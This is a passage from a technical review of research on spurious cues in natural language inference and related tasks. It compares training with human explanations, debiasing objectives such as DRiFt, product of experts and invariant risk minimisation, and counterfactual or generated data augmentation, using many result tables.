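Chen and colleagues count the extracting models as more robust on four of the five tasks because their scores fell less under attack. But on MultiRC and SQuAD, the scores fell less mainly because they started lower. After the attack, the extracting models scored clearly higher than the other models on FEVER and beer reviews, about the same on MultiRC, slightly lower on SQuAD, and much lower on hotel reviews.

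Selecting part of a text doesn't help if the selector picks the same words that mislead the predictor. In the hotel task, for example, the model had learned to judge cleanliness, and when the team added "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean", it selected the adjective 98.5% of the time.

Training the selector on human choices made the drop larger on all three tasks that had such choices. On FEVER, with the added sentence at the start, the supervised model selected both the right evidence and the added sentence for 77% of items, compared with 34% for the unsupervised one. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) reports that human-marked extracts also failed to protect models against a different attack, which inserts trigger words to change the selected text while keeping the prediction the same.

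These attacks appear only at test time. The training data does not link the added sentence to a label, so the experiments measure distraction more than reliance on a learned cue. Even so, they are a reason not to assume that human explanations help a model ignore irrelevant text.

### Unfamiliar tasks and newer models

*Self-Rationalization in the Wild* has the widest range of tests. It fine-tuned T5-Large and OLMo-7B to write a label and then an explanation, using either e-SNLI or e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with explanations by GPT-3. It tested about 700 models on 19 unfamiliar datasets covering inference, fact-checking and errors in machine-written summaries. OLMo trained on 128 e-FEVER examples per class had the best average F1 score, 63.2, compared with 55.7 when trained on as many e-SNLI examples. On HANS, the scores were 65.9 and 51.7, respectively.

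The choice of training data clearly mattered, but none of the baselines described in the study was trained on labels alone, so the study can't show whether explanations raised or lowered any of these scores. More accurate models also wrote more acceptable explanations, but this doesn't resolve the question, since being good at the task would improve both accuracy and explanations.

Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, included a label-only control. They collected 34 Chinese datasets, had a commercial model write explanations for the correct labels, and fine-tuned Qwen1.5 models of several sizes. Besides training models to write the explanation before or after the label, they tried training them to produce the two as separate outputs for the same input. They averaged the training error separately for each kind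 of output so that long explanations would not outweigh short labels. At test time, a model trained this way gives only a label.

| Training output | 0.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 73.4% | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| Explanation, then label | 61.3% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| Label, then explanation | 68.1% | 84.4% | 89.9% |
| Label and explanation separately | 77.0% | 88.8% | 91.8% |

These are averages over five tasks the models had trained on. Both usual orders of explanation and label did worse than labels alone at every model size, and putting the explanation first did worst. The gap was smaller for larger models, as in the GPT-3 series.

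To test explanations on unseen tasks, Shi and colleagues trained models on all the task types except the one being tested. The only explanation method they compared with training on labels alone was the separate-output method. Explanations raised accuracy on all four test tasks, with an average gain of 8.1 points for the 0.5B model, 4.2 for the 1.8B model and 1.1 for the 7B model. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the gains for the 7B model could be noise. The results show that explanations can help small models transfer to new tasks, but Shi and colleagues did not test whether the models relied on cues.

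Explanations in a prompt can also help on some tasks, but accuracy barely improved on the two tasks most similar to the planted-cue experiments. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) gave four models (GPT-4o-mini, two versions of Llama 3 and Mistral 7B) six worked examples with or without explanations. On commonsense questions from ECQA, average accuracy was 79.1% without explanations and 79.9% with the best kind, those written by GPT-4o-mini. On e-SNLI, it was 72.4% without explanations and 72.6% with human ones, while explanations written by o3-mini lowered it to 60.8%.

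Gains were much larger on spotting sarcasm (58.7% to 81.4%) and evaluating logical expressions (67.1% to 91.6%). Models that were only asked to reason step by step, with no examples, reached 75.2% and 80.6% on these tasks, so a good part of the gain may come from writing out the reasoning before the answer. Like the Chinese study, this comparison has a proper control but does not test cues.

In *Investigating Self-Rationalizing Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, T5-base was also more accurate on CommonsenseQA when fine-tuned without explanations, while the difference on e-SNLI was very small. Many of its commonsense explanations were formulaic. On one version of the dataset, 46.3% followed the pattern that the answer "is the only" thing of some kind, compared with only 4.2% of the training explanations. A model can learn to fill in such a template with little reasoning about the question,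 which may be why explanations help less on commonsense tasks.

### Why do the results disagree?

Three of the fine-tuning studies have both a label-only control and a test of reliance on cues:

| | Ludan and colleagues | Ross and colleagues | Kavumba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues | Planted, mostly at strength 1 | Natural | Natural |
| Order | Explanation first | Label first | Label first |
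| Training items | 1,000 or 4,000 | 1,000 to 100,000 | About 183,000, plus ANLI |
| Largest model | GPT-3 Davinci | 774M | 11B |
| Effect of explanations | Large benefit on two of four tasks | Small benefit with little data, harm with much | Large benefit on most tests, mixed on HANS |

Cue strength best explains the difference between the first two columns. In Ludan and colleagues' e-SNLI experiments, explanations began to help only at a cue strength between 0.6 and 0.8. The strongest single cue in SNLI has a strength of about 0.2, and even an inserted marker as accurate as a hypothesis-only classifier would reach only about 0.55. The planted-cue results themselves therefore predict that explanations will help little on natural SNLI, or hurt slightly. The cues in CommonsenseQA are weaker still, so there is even less to gain.

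Studies also disagree because they use different measures. Ludan and colleagues measured reliance on the cue separately from accuracy, so they could see when explanations lowered both. Accuracy on a hard subset or a challenge set doesn't separate the two, so a model that follows cues less but makes more other mistakes can appear to follow them more.

More training data seems to have opposite effects on the two kinds of cue. It made a planted cue that always predicted the label easier to learn, so explanations had more reliance on the cue to prevent. Natural data contains many items that contradict each cue, and a larger dataset has more of them, so a model trained on labels alone may learn to discount the cue. This would fit the 2022 results, but not the gains in the third column, which came with the most data.

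The effect of explanations doesn't vary consistently with model size either. Explanations badly hurt the smallest models in the planted-cue experiments, but in the 2023 study they helped a T5 with 60 million parameters gain 14 points on the hard subset. In Shi's experiments on unseen tasks, the smallest model gained the most.

The order of the label and explanation in the output may matter against a perfect cue, but it can't explain why the second and third columns differ, since both studies put the label first. The studies also shared some models and test items. Yet with large training sets, explanations made BART-base worse in one study and 6 points better in the other on the items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

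Differences in training are a more likely cause. Ross and colleagues trained for up to 50 passes through the data, stopping when accuracy no longer improved, and tuned the learning rate separately for each setting. Kavumba and colleagues trained for at most three passes. In their follow-up with 20,000 e-SNLI items, BART-large's label-only accuracy ranged from 59.1% to 88.6% across five wordings of the prompt. Ross's version reached 84.6% with only 1,000 items. Some of the 2023 controls were therefore badly trained, which makes explanations look more useful than they are.

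That can't account for all of the gain. T5-3B's label-only accuracy hardly varied between wordings, and explanations still raised its average score from 76.9% to 87.8% on items edited to change the label. T5-3B is about four times as large as any model in the 2022 study, so explanations may help more at that size even when the label comes first.

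## Do other training objectives work against planted cues, and then against natural ones?

Several methods change the training objective but keep the same items and labels, whereas explanations add new text to the training data. Two of these methods prevented roughly half to three quarters of the damage from a planted marker. On natural cues, the results range from a large gain on one kind of HANS pair to no gain.

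### Training on what the cue leaves unexplained

He and colleagues proposed a method called DRiFt, short for "debias by residual fitting", which works as follows:

1. Train a cue model on input that isn't enough for the task, such as the hypothesis alone.
2. Freeze the cue model. For each training item, multiply its probability for each label by the main model's probability, and rescale the products so that they add up to 1. Train the main model to make the product for the correct label as high as possible.
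3. Discard the cue model, and test the main model alone.

Multiplying probabilities in this way is known as a product of experts. If the cue model gives label *k* the probability *c*(*k*) and the main model gives it *m*(*k*), the combined probability is

*p*(*k*) = *c*(*k*)*m*(*k*) / Σⱼ *c*(*j*)*m*(*j*).

The training error is −log *p*(*y*), where *y* is the correct label. Its gradient with respect to the main model's raw score for *y* is *p*(*y*) − 1, compared with *m*(*y*) − 1 in ordinary training. As *c*(*y*) approaches 1, so does *p*(*y*), and the gradient approaches 0. The main model therefore learns almost nothing from an item that the cue model already solves.

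Suppose the main model gives each of three labels a probability of 1/3. The table shows how strongly one training item pushes up the model's score for the correct label.

| What the cue suggests | Cue model's probability for the correct label | Push, ordinary training | Push, DRiFt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct label | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Nothing | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| A wrong label | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

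An item that goes against the cue now counts 9.5 times as much as one that agrees with it, which exactly cancels the advantage of learning the cue. Suppose 90% of hypotheses with a negation are contradictions, and the cue model has learned this rate. In ordinary training, the undecided main model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.33, which is 0.57 below the true rate, so these items push it towards the cue by that amount on average. With DRiFt, the combined prediction is already 0.90, so the average push is zero. The main model can still lower its error by learning what distinguishes the 90% from the other 10%.

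He et al. tested DRiFt on SNLI with the label words they had inserted, using a hypothesis-only BERT as the cue model. As long as some items had a wrong label word, models trained with DRiFt lost at most about 5 points, compared with about 20 for ordinary models.

DRiFt also failed when every label word was correct, because the cue model predicted every label correctly and the main model received no gradient. He and colleagues conclude that such a dataset needs more information, such as additional data. Human explanations also provide information, which may be why they helped on Ludan and colleagues' filtered sets, where the cue predicted every label and a product of experts would have had no counterexamples to learn from.

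For natural cues, the team trained BERT on MNLI with three cue models. The HANS columns give F1 scores out of 100 for pairs that look like entailment but aren't.

| Input of the cue model | MNLI accuracy | HANS, words reordered | HANS, neighbouring words | HANS, whole clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 84.5% | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| Hypothesis only | 84.3% | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
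| Words of both sentences, without their order | 82.1% | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 |
| Word overlap, negation and length | 81.7% | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |

These gains are large, and F1 for the true entailments rose as well, so they don't come from just answering "entailment" less often. The cue model built around word overlap did best on average, as expected. Oddly, the best score on reordered pairs came with a cue model that had no access to the premise and so couldn't measure overlap. Chance may have played a part, since the published scores have no error bars and reordered pairs include the subject-object swaps, on which BERT's accuracy varies widely between training runs.

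The method helped much less on the test set that appends "false is not true", where BERT's F1 for entailment rose from 2.4 to between 4.3 and 17.9.

DRiFt requires the experimenter to know roughly where the cue is. It lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI by between 0.2 and 2.8 points. Weaker models lost more, and Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order, fell from 72.2% to 58.8% with the overlap cue model, probably because DRiFt trained it to ignore most of what it could learn.

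Deleting every item that the cue model gets right is simpler but much more damaging. BERT's accuracy on SNLI fell from 90.8% to 71.2% with the hypothesis-only cue model, and to 35.8%, about chance, with the cue model that saw unordered words. On most of the remaining items, the cue points to the wrong label, so the model learns the cue in reverse.

### Letting a weak model find the cue

Sanh and colleagues wanted a method that works when nobody knows what the cue is. They kept the product of experts but replaced the specially designed cue model with TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters to BERT's 110 million. TinyBERT received the whole input and trained on the same data. They reasoned that a model this small would mostly learn whatever is easy, and that spurious cues are easier to learn than the task.

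The team checked this by examining 1,000 MNLI training items that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence. It had predicted "contradiction" for 46% of them, nearly all with a negation in the hypothesis, and "entailment" for 51%, most with at least five words shared between the two sentences. TinyBERT had thus learned the dataset's two best-known cues without guidance. It also seemed to associate words such as "dull" and "boring" with contradiction.

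In the planted-cue test, with a digit in front of each hypothesis, the main model's accuracy fell more slowly than an ordinary model's once the digit was right for at least 60% of the training items. As that share approached 100%, the new method failed too, because there were hardly any items left that TinyBERT got wrong. TinyBERT's accuracy fell to 0% when the share was 90%. The paper describes the test digits as random, but a model that always followed random digits would be right about a third of the time, not 0%. The test digits may therefore have always been wrong, which would make the drops larger than in He and colleagues' version.

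The next table shows the results on natural cues, including results that Sanh and colleagues reprint for two related methods. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) specified the cues in advance and trained the cue model and the main model together. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) used a second BERT, made weak by training it on only 2,000 items.

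| Training method for BERT | MNLI | HANS, overlap rule right | HANS, overlap rule wrong | MNLI hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% | 77.0% |
| Cues specified in advance | 84.2% | 96.0% | 33.3% | 76.8% |
| BERT trained on 2,000 items as cue model | 80.7% | 86.1% | 55.2% | – |
| TinyBERT as cue model | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% | 76.5% |
| TinyBERT, with some ordinary training error added | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% | 77.6% |

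With TinyBERT as the cue model, accuracy more than doubled where the overlap rule is wrong but fell by 17 points where the rule is right. Overall HANS accuracy rose only from 62.4% to 68.8%, so much of the change came from the model answering "entailment" less often. Accuracy hardly changed on the hard subset, which contains items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. The method therefore worked against word overlap but had little effect on cues inside the hypothesis, even though TinyBERT had clearly learned the negation cue.

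The method doesn't require naming the cue, but it does require choosing how weak to make the cue model. With a cue model of 41 million parameters, the main model scored 97% where the overlap rule is wrong, 3% where it is right and 28% on MNLI. A cue model that strong solves many items without relying on cues, so the main model learns to avoid correct answers as well as cues. The large drop in ordinary accuracy makes this problem easy to notice. With TinyBERT as the cue model, the method lowered MNLI accuracy by 3.2 points, or by 1.2 when the training objective also included the ordinary training error.

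Knowing the cue can still help. On a fact-checking dataset that other researchers had balanced to remove giveaway wording, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' method raised accuracy from 56.5% to 66.3%, while the TinyBERT version raised it from 55.1% to 60.0%.

A model can give better answers and still encode the cue. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, measured how easily a classifier could extract known cues from a model's internal representations. The more strongly training had pushed the model away from a cue, the easier the cue was to extract. Perhaps a model needs to detect a cue to correct for it. If so, later fine-tuning on skewed data might quickly restore the old behaviour.

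### Training for what stays the same

For invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the experimenter divides the training data into groups, called environments. The strength of the cue varies between environments, but the real relation between text and label stays the same. Training then favours a model whose predictions are right in every environment without adjusting the model for each one.

In the practical version, one multiplies all the model's scores by a number *w* and checks whether changing *w* from 1 would reduce the error *R* in environment *e*. Training minimises

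Σₑ [*R*ₑ + λ(d*R*ₑ/d*w*)²], with the derivative taken at *w* = 1.

Suppose a cue matches one of two labels 80% of the time in the first environment and 90% in the second. A model that uses only the cue will learn to be 85% confident, which is a score of log(0.85/0.15), or 1.73. That is too confident for the first environment and not confident enough for the second, and the derivatives are 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.80) = 0.087 and −0.087. Squared and multiplied by a λ of 10,000, each adds about 75 to an ordinary error of about 0.4. If the real feature is right 75% of the time in both environments, a model that uses it with 75% confidence has no penalty. Training therefore leads the model to use the real feature, although it fits the training labels less well.

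Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, tested whether this holds as the data becomes more realistic. They compared IRM with ordinary training in three settings, averaging results over five runs.

The team started with the artificial letter-matching task from *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, using the percentages in the example above. They flipped a quarter of the training labels at random and appended a letter that predicted the label more reliably than the match did. Without the flipped labels, the match would have been the better predictor, and an ordinary model would have gained nothing by using the extra letter. In the test set, the labels were correct and the extra letter always pointed to the wrong one. The ordinary model scored 85.3% in training and 0% in the test. The IRM model scored 75.4% and 100%, as the theory predicts.

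The second experiment put one of three marker tokens in front of every SNLI hypothesis. The marker matched the label for 70% of items in one environment and 90% in the other.

| Training method for BERT | Marker right for 80% of test items | Marker random | Marker always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No markers in training | 90.0% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Ordinary, with markers | 93.5% | 85.2% | 79.2% |
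| IRM, with markers | 92.3% | 87.2% | 83.5% |

IRM recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy on the last two tests. By the simple model used for accuracy drops, the ordinary model followed a random marker on about 7% of items and the IRM model on about 4%. Dranker and colleagues point out that the sentences alone allow about 90% accuracy while the marker is right only 80% of the time, so the ordinary model didn't rely heavily on the marker and IRM had little to correct. But IRM still didn't remove all of that reliance.

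The third experiment used natural cues. The team couldn't set the strength of these cues directly, so they trained a cue model, as for DRiFt, and sorted the training items by whether that model was confidently right, confidently wrong or unsure. They then drew from the three groups to build environments with the cue strengths they wanted. They did this for hypothesis cues in SNLI and for word overlap in MNLI, where they merged the neutral and contradiction labels.

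This table shows the method's results, from the artificial task to HANS. Each row uses test items where the cue is misleading. The scores are accuracies, except for overlap in MNLI, which is an average F1.

| Data and cue | Ordinary training | IRM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial letters, planted letter | 0.0 | 100.0 | +100.0 |
| SNLI, planted marker | 79.2 | 83.5 | +4.3 |
| SNLI, natural hypothesis cues | 62.6 | 65.1 | +2.5 |
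| MNLI, natural word overlap | 62.7 | 64.1 | +1.5 |
| HANS, words reordered | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| HANS, whole clause | 5.8 | 1.8 | −4.0 |

The gain for hypothesis cues is about twice its standard error. The gain for word overlap is smaller than its standard error and came entirely from entailments with low overlap. On pairs with high overlap that aren't entailments, the kind HANS contains, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 77.8%, so the gain on MNLI is compatible with the loss on HANS. Dranker and colleagues suggest that the cues in HANS differ from those in the environments they built, and that IRM can't extrapolate from one to the other.

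They give several reasons for the decline from planted to natural cues. The items on which the hypothesis cues mislead are harder for people too. Two of the five annotators disagreed with the majority label on 31% of these items, compared with 11% of the items on which the cues are right. Natural cues are also less common. Every item had a planted marker, but only 82% had a usable hypothesis cue and 52% had a usable overlap cue. The overlap cue model was right only 48% of the time, so it probably sorted the items badly.

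The team then varied how common the cue was, how strong it was and how much training data there was. IRM did better relative to ordinary training when a natural cue was common and strong and the dataset was large. With word overlap as the cue, IRM beat ordinary training only at the largest dataset size, about 150,000 items. In some of these smaller experiments, IRM runs collapsed to near-chance accuracy even on the training data. Researchers can spot and discard such runs, but they then have to train extra ones.

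IRM requires the same knowledge as DRiFt, plus enough data to build environments that differ. In the SNLI experiment on natural cues, it lowered scores by 1.8 points on items without a cue and by 6.0 points on items where the cue is right. It would not help on a filtered dataset where the cue predicts every label, because the cue's strength could not differ between environments.

### Why planted cues are easier to correct

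A planted marker is a single feature in a known place, but natural data has many overlapping cues, and a method that corrects for one leaves the others. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) uses a simplified linear classifier to show why removing one cue can make some answers worse. The real feature and each cue add to the correct label's score when they point to that label and subtract from it when they don't. Suppose the real feature has a weight of 1.0, word overlap 1.5 and negation 1.2. If overlap points to the correct label and negation doesn't, the score is 1.0 + 1.5 − 1.2 = 1.3, and the classifier is correct. If training removes the overlap cue, the score falls to −0.2 and the classifier is wrong.

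The worst case still improves, from 1.0 − 1.5 − 1.2 = −1.7 to −0.2. Alavi confirmed both effects in image classifiers that relied on the background and on a watermark. Training on images with swapped backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on photos where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. The analysis concerns edited training data, but the same arithmetic should apply to any objective that removes one cue and not another. That would explain how a method can do well on HANS without improving accuracy on the hard subset.

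Ravuru and Srivastava recently compared these objectives on natural cues, running each method three times. After ordinary training on MNLI, BERT scored 52.4% on HANS. A product of experts raised this to 63.8%, and a version that also reweighted items by their cues reached 65.0%. Both lost at most 1.2 points on MNLI. The method from *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), which penalises reliance on the cue in the model's internal representation, reached 59.6%. LEACE, which erases the cues from the representation, lost about 15 points on MNLI. This fits the earlier point about "not", because a model needs the erased information to understand the sentence.

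RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS with ordinary training, almost 10 points more than BERT with the best training objective. A product of experts added 3.5 points to RoBERTa's score. Better pretraining therefore did more against this cue than any of the training objectives. It didn't help on comments labelled for toxicity, where RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy after ordinary training was 3.3 points below BERT's.

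*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025) reports that its method scored 71.9% on HANS, compared with 54.3% for ordinary training, and raised accuracy on MNLI itself from 58.9% to 65.3%. Entailments with high word overlap and contradictions with a negation had been deleted from the MNLI training set to remove its dominant cues. In the remaining examples, high overlap predicts "not entailment" and negation predicts "not contradiction". The low MNLI scores suggest that the models learned these reversed cues, so the results are better evidence about a strongly skewed training set than about one without obvious cues.

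### Gradients and symbols in newer methods

*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SART, a method that detects harmful training items from their gradients. SART measures how well each item's gradient aligns, on a scale from −1 to 1, with the gradient on a separate validation set where the shortcut doesn't hold. It also measures the share of the item's gradient that comes from the final answer rather than the reasoning before it. The item's score *S* is the amount, if any, by which its alignment falls below 0.3, plus the amount, if any, by which its answer share exceeds 0.5. Its weight in training is *e*^(−3*S*). An item with an alignment of 0 and an answer share of 0.9 has a score of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 and a weight of 0.12.

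SART also changes the direction of suspicious gradients. It halves the part that comes from the answer and removes the part that lies along the validation gradient. Removing the second part makes sense when it points against the validation gradient, but the published formula also removes it for an item with an alignment of 0.2, where it would have helped.

SART's results look far better than those of any older method. Averaged over three tasks, its accuracy on items where the shortcut misleads was 87.9%, compared with 19.4% for ordinary training and 34.4% for IRM. However, the tasks are small and artificial, and the model has only 3.2 million parameters. In one task, the model must decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether the first is at least 5. For 70% of the training items, the label follows the shortcut even when that makes it wrong, so 7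 + 1 can count as "at least 10". This makes the task closer to learning from mislabelled data than to learning from the skewed training sets that Ludan and colleagues build, in which every label is correct.

The method also relies on 500 correctly labelled validation items, which help a lot when there are only 2,000 training items. Cao and colleagues don't report how well a model does when simply trained on those 500. SART doesn't need a description of the cue, but it does need cue-free data and about 2.5 times the computation. The tests can't show how much SART lowers ordinary accuracy, because none of them follows the same labelling rule as the training data.

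*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) addresses associations that a model picked up in pretraining. The method keeps the ordinary training objective and changes the input. GPT-4o-mini finds the events in a problem, such as a husband setting an alarm, and replaces them with randomly chosen capital letters. The model trains on the converted problems, and test problems are converted the same way.

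They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on PrOntoQA, where the model judges whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. The test problems describe familiar situations, implausible ones made by swapping events, or invented ones with meaningless names.

| Training data and output | Familiar | Implausible | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 original items, answer only | 99.8% | 61.5% | 71.3% |
| 100 original items, reasoning and answer | 99.5% | 70.8% | 79.0% |
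| 100 items with letters, answer only | 89.0% | 83.8% | 88.8% |
| 100 items with letters, reasoning and answer | 87.5% | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| 90% of the data, original, answer only | 100.0% | 58.0% | 77.3% |
| 90% of the data, original, reasoning and answer | 100.0% | 74.0% | 83.8% |
| 90% of the data with letters, answer only | 99.3% | 91.5% | 95.5% |
| 90% of the data with letters, reasoning and answer | 99.5% | 93.0% | 96.8% |

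Training on written reasoning helped with implausible problems, in line with Ludan and colleagues' results on explanations, but replacing the events with letters helped more. Adding more original data didn't fix the problem. Using letters lowered scores on familiar problems by 11 to 12 points with 100 training items. Gui and Ji write that the drop was no more than 3 points, which holds only for the larger training set. On CLadder, a set of questions about cause and effect, training on both letters and reasoning raised accuracy on implausible problems from 68.9% to 78.0% with 100 items, but lowered it from 95.7% to 94.6% with most of the data.

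The experimenter needs to know only that the events' identity is irrelevant to the task, not which events the model associates with which answers. Their identity is irrelevant in formal logic but not in commonsense questions. If the turkey and the elephant in the ComVE example were replaced with A and B, nobody could tell which one fits in a fridge.

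## Can changing the training data or the training prompt remove the cue's influence?

Most of the alternative training objectives fail when a cue predicts every label, because the data has no counterexamples to learn from. People or language models can write counterexamples, and a filter can discard items that strengthen a cue. A newer approach leaves the items unchanged and mentions the cue in the training prompt.

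### Editing an item until its label changes

In counterfactual augmentation, people edit an item just enough to make a different label correct, and the model trains on both versions. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowd workers do this for 2,500 SNLI pairs. In one pair, the premise describes an older man with glasses, and the hypothesis, "The man has no glasses", contradicts it. Changing the hypothesis to "The man wears glasses" makes the label entailment, and changing it to "The man wears bifocals" makes the label neutral.

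Workers also edited the premise and kept the hypothesis, so the same hypothesis appears with all three labels. This more directly breaks the link between a cue in the hypothesis and the label. The table shows BERT's accuracy after training on different data.

| Training items | Ordinary pairs | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
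| 8,300 original and edited | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

When the training sets with and without the edits each had 8,300 items, the edits raised accuracy on edited premises by 20 points and lowered it on ordinary pairs by about 4. BERT trained on sixty times as much ordinary data was still 10 points less accurate on edited premises than BERT trained with the edits.

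The edited premises are a harsh test because the original label is never correct there. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis gives the same answer to the original pair and to both of its edits, so it gets one of the two edits right only when it is wrong about the original. A hypothesis-only classifier that scores 69.0% on ordinary pairs should therefore score about 15.5% on edited premises, and it scored 15.4%. The hypothesis was much less informative in the mixture of original and edited items. When Kaushik and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only classifier on that mixture, its accuracy on ordinary pairs was 44.0%, compared with 60.2% when they trained it on the same number of original items.

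The method also worked on film reviews. Workers who turned a good review into a bad one had no reason to change words like "romantic" or "horror", so these words stopped predicting the rating. BERT scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews after training on original and edited film reviews, compared with 80.0% after training on the same number of original film reviews alone.

Edits should also weaken a planted cue if they leave the cue in place, though Kaushik and colleagues tested only natural cues. In a filtered set whose cue predicts every label, one could add an edited twin for a share *r* of the items, split equally between the two labels. Each twin would have the same cue as its original but the opposite label, so the cue strength would fall from 1 to (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*). Twins for a quarter of the items would lower it to 0.6, where GPT-3 Davinci followed the cluster cue far less than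 at full strength. At the 65 cents that Kaushik and colleagues paid per edit, this would cost about $160 for a set of 1,000 items, plus the cost of checking the labels.

### Why edits can make a cue stronger

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that edited data can also do harm by teaching a model to ignore useful information. In their example, the premise is that a lady stands next to her two children, who are eating pizza, and the hypothesis is that the two children are eating something. An editor can make the hypothesis false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If editors change only verbs, the number of children stays the same in the true and false versions, as does any spurious cue, so the model learns to ignore both.

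In one experiment, the human edits were sorted by type, and RoBERTa was trained on 700 original items plus 700 edits of a single type. The baseline was trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI items.

| Training data | Test on replaced words | Test on inserted words | Test on changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Edits that replace words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

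Training on each kind of edit improved accuracy on test items edited in the same way but reduced it on items edited in other ways. When Joshi and He included more types of edit in a training set of fixed size, accuracy on MNLI rose.

The editors had also repeated the habits of the original SNLI workers. Hypotheses with a negation were contradictions even more often in the edited data than in ordinary SNLI, and pairs with high word overlap were entailments more often. Models trained on the edited data scored 55.7% on MNLI items that have a negation in the hypothesis but aren't contradictions, compared with 63.3% for models trained on ordinary data. Both kinds of model scored below 10% on the HANS pairs where the overlap rule fails, which is too low to tell whether the stronger overlap cue mattered.

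The benefit of edited data faded with more data and better pretraining. Beyond about 2,000 training items, training on ordinary SNLI data gave higher accuracy on MNLI than training on the same amount of edited data. The edits lowered RoBERTa's MNLI accuracy from 73.8% to 70.0% and hardly changed BERT's. With BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, adding more edited items worsened performance on another dataset.

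The large gains on inference reported in 2019 were measured on items that the same group of workers had edited under the same instructions, so part of the improvement may come from training on similar edits. This doesn't explain the gains on Amazon reviews, so edits may work better for sentiment than for inference, where many more kinds of change can alter the label.

### Generating and filtering new items

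Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, replaced the training set with a more balanced one. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to write a premise, a label and a matching hypothesis, and discarded items when a RoBERTa-large classifier gave the label a low probability. They then built the new dataset from the remaining items in batches. Before each batch, they calculated the z-statistic that Ross and colleagues used to find cues. They calculated it for words, word pairs, length, word overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only BERT, and rejected every item that had one of the features most skewed toward its label.

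Without further training, GPT-2 copied the cues so thoroughly that the filter rejected about 85% of the items it generated from SNLI, so the team also trained it to avoid the skewed features. The table shows BERT's results. The hard subsets in the table contain the items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

| Training data | SNLI | SNLI hard subset | MNLI | MNLI hard subset | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
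| Original | 90.5% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 75.9% | 54.4% |
| Original plus filtered new items | 90.7% | 81.8% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 62.6% |
| Both filtered | 88.1% | 82.8% | 83.4% | 79.2% | 67.7% |

Wu and colleagues' data helped against both hypothesis cues and word overlap, whereas using TinyBERT as a cue model had helped only against overlap. Filtering the original items as well produced the best results on HANS and the hard subsets, but lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI by 2.4 points. Combining the data with a product of experts raised accuracy on the SNLI hard subset to 84.5%.

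These gains may not come entirely from weaker cues. The new training sets were 1.7 to 2.1 times as large as the originals, and a stronger model had vetted the generated labels. Still, extra data alone wouldn't explain why filtering the original items lowered ordinary accuracy but raised accuracy on the hard subsets. Better models benefited less. RoBERTa-large gained 2.9 points on HANS and 0.3 on the MNLI hard subset.

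Yang, Hwang and So (2024), in *Relation-based Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Contrastive Learning for Robustifying Natural Language Inference Models*, automated the edits. Their program replaces a noun with a related one, so that "musician" becomes "person" for entailment, "guitarist" for neutral or "cowboy" for contradiction. A T5 model generates more sentences for each label. Before ordinary training, the classifier learns to give sentence pairs with the same label similar internal representations and pairs with different labels dissimilar ones.

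BERT's accuracy on the human-edited premises rose from 41.8% to 47.5%, far below the 64.6% that Kaushik and colleagues achieved with human edits. On MNLI, its accuracy rose from 52.1% to 60.1%, though the new data without the extra training step raised it to 59.5%. The baseline was trained on fewer than 2,000 items, so some of the gain probably comes from having more data.

### Edits written by a current language model

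In December 2025, Román Jaimes used GPT-5 mini to edit SNLI premises so that the same hypothesis had a different label. To choose items, he listed the 20 word pairs most closely tied to each label, such as "nobody is" for contradiction, and sampled items that contained them. In one item, GPT-5 mini replaced a dog jumping for a toy with a dog swimming underwater for it. He kept only the edits that both GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted.

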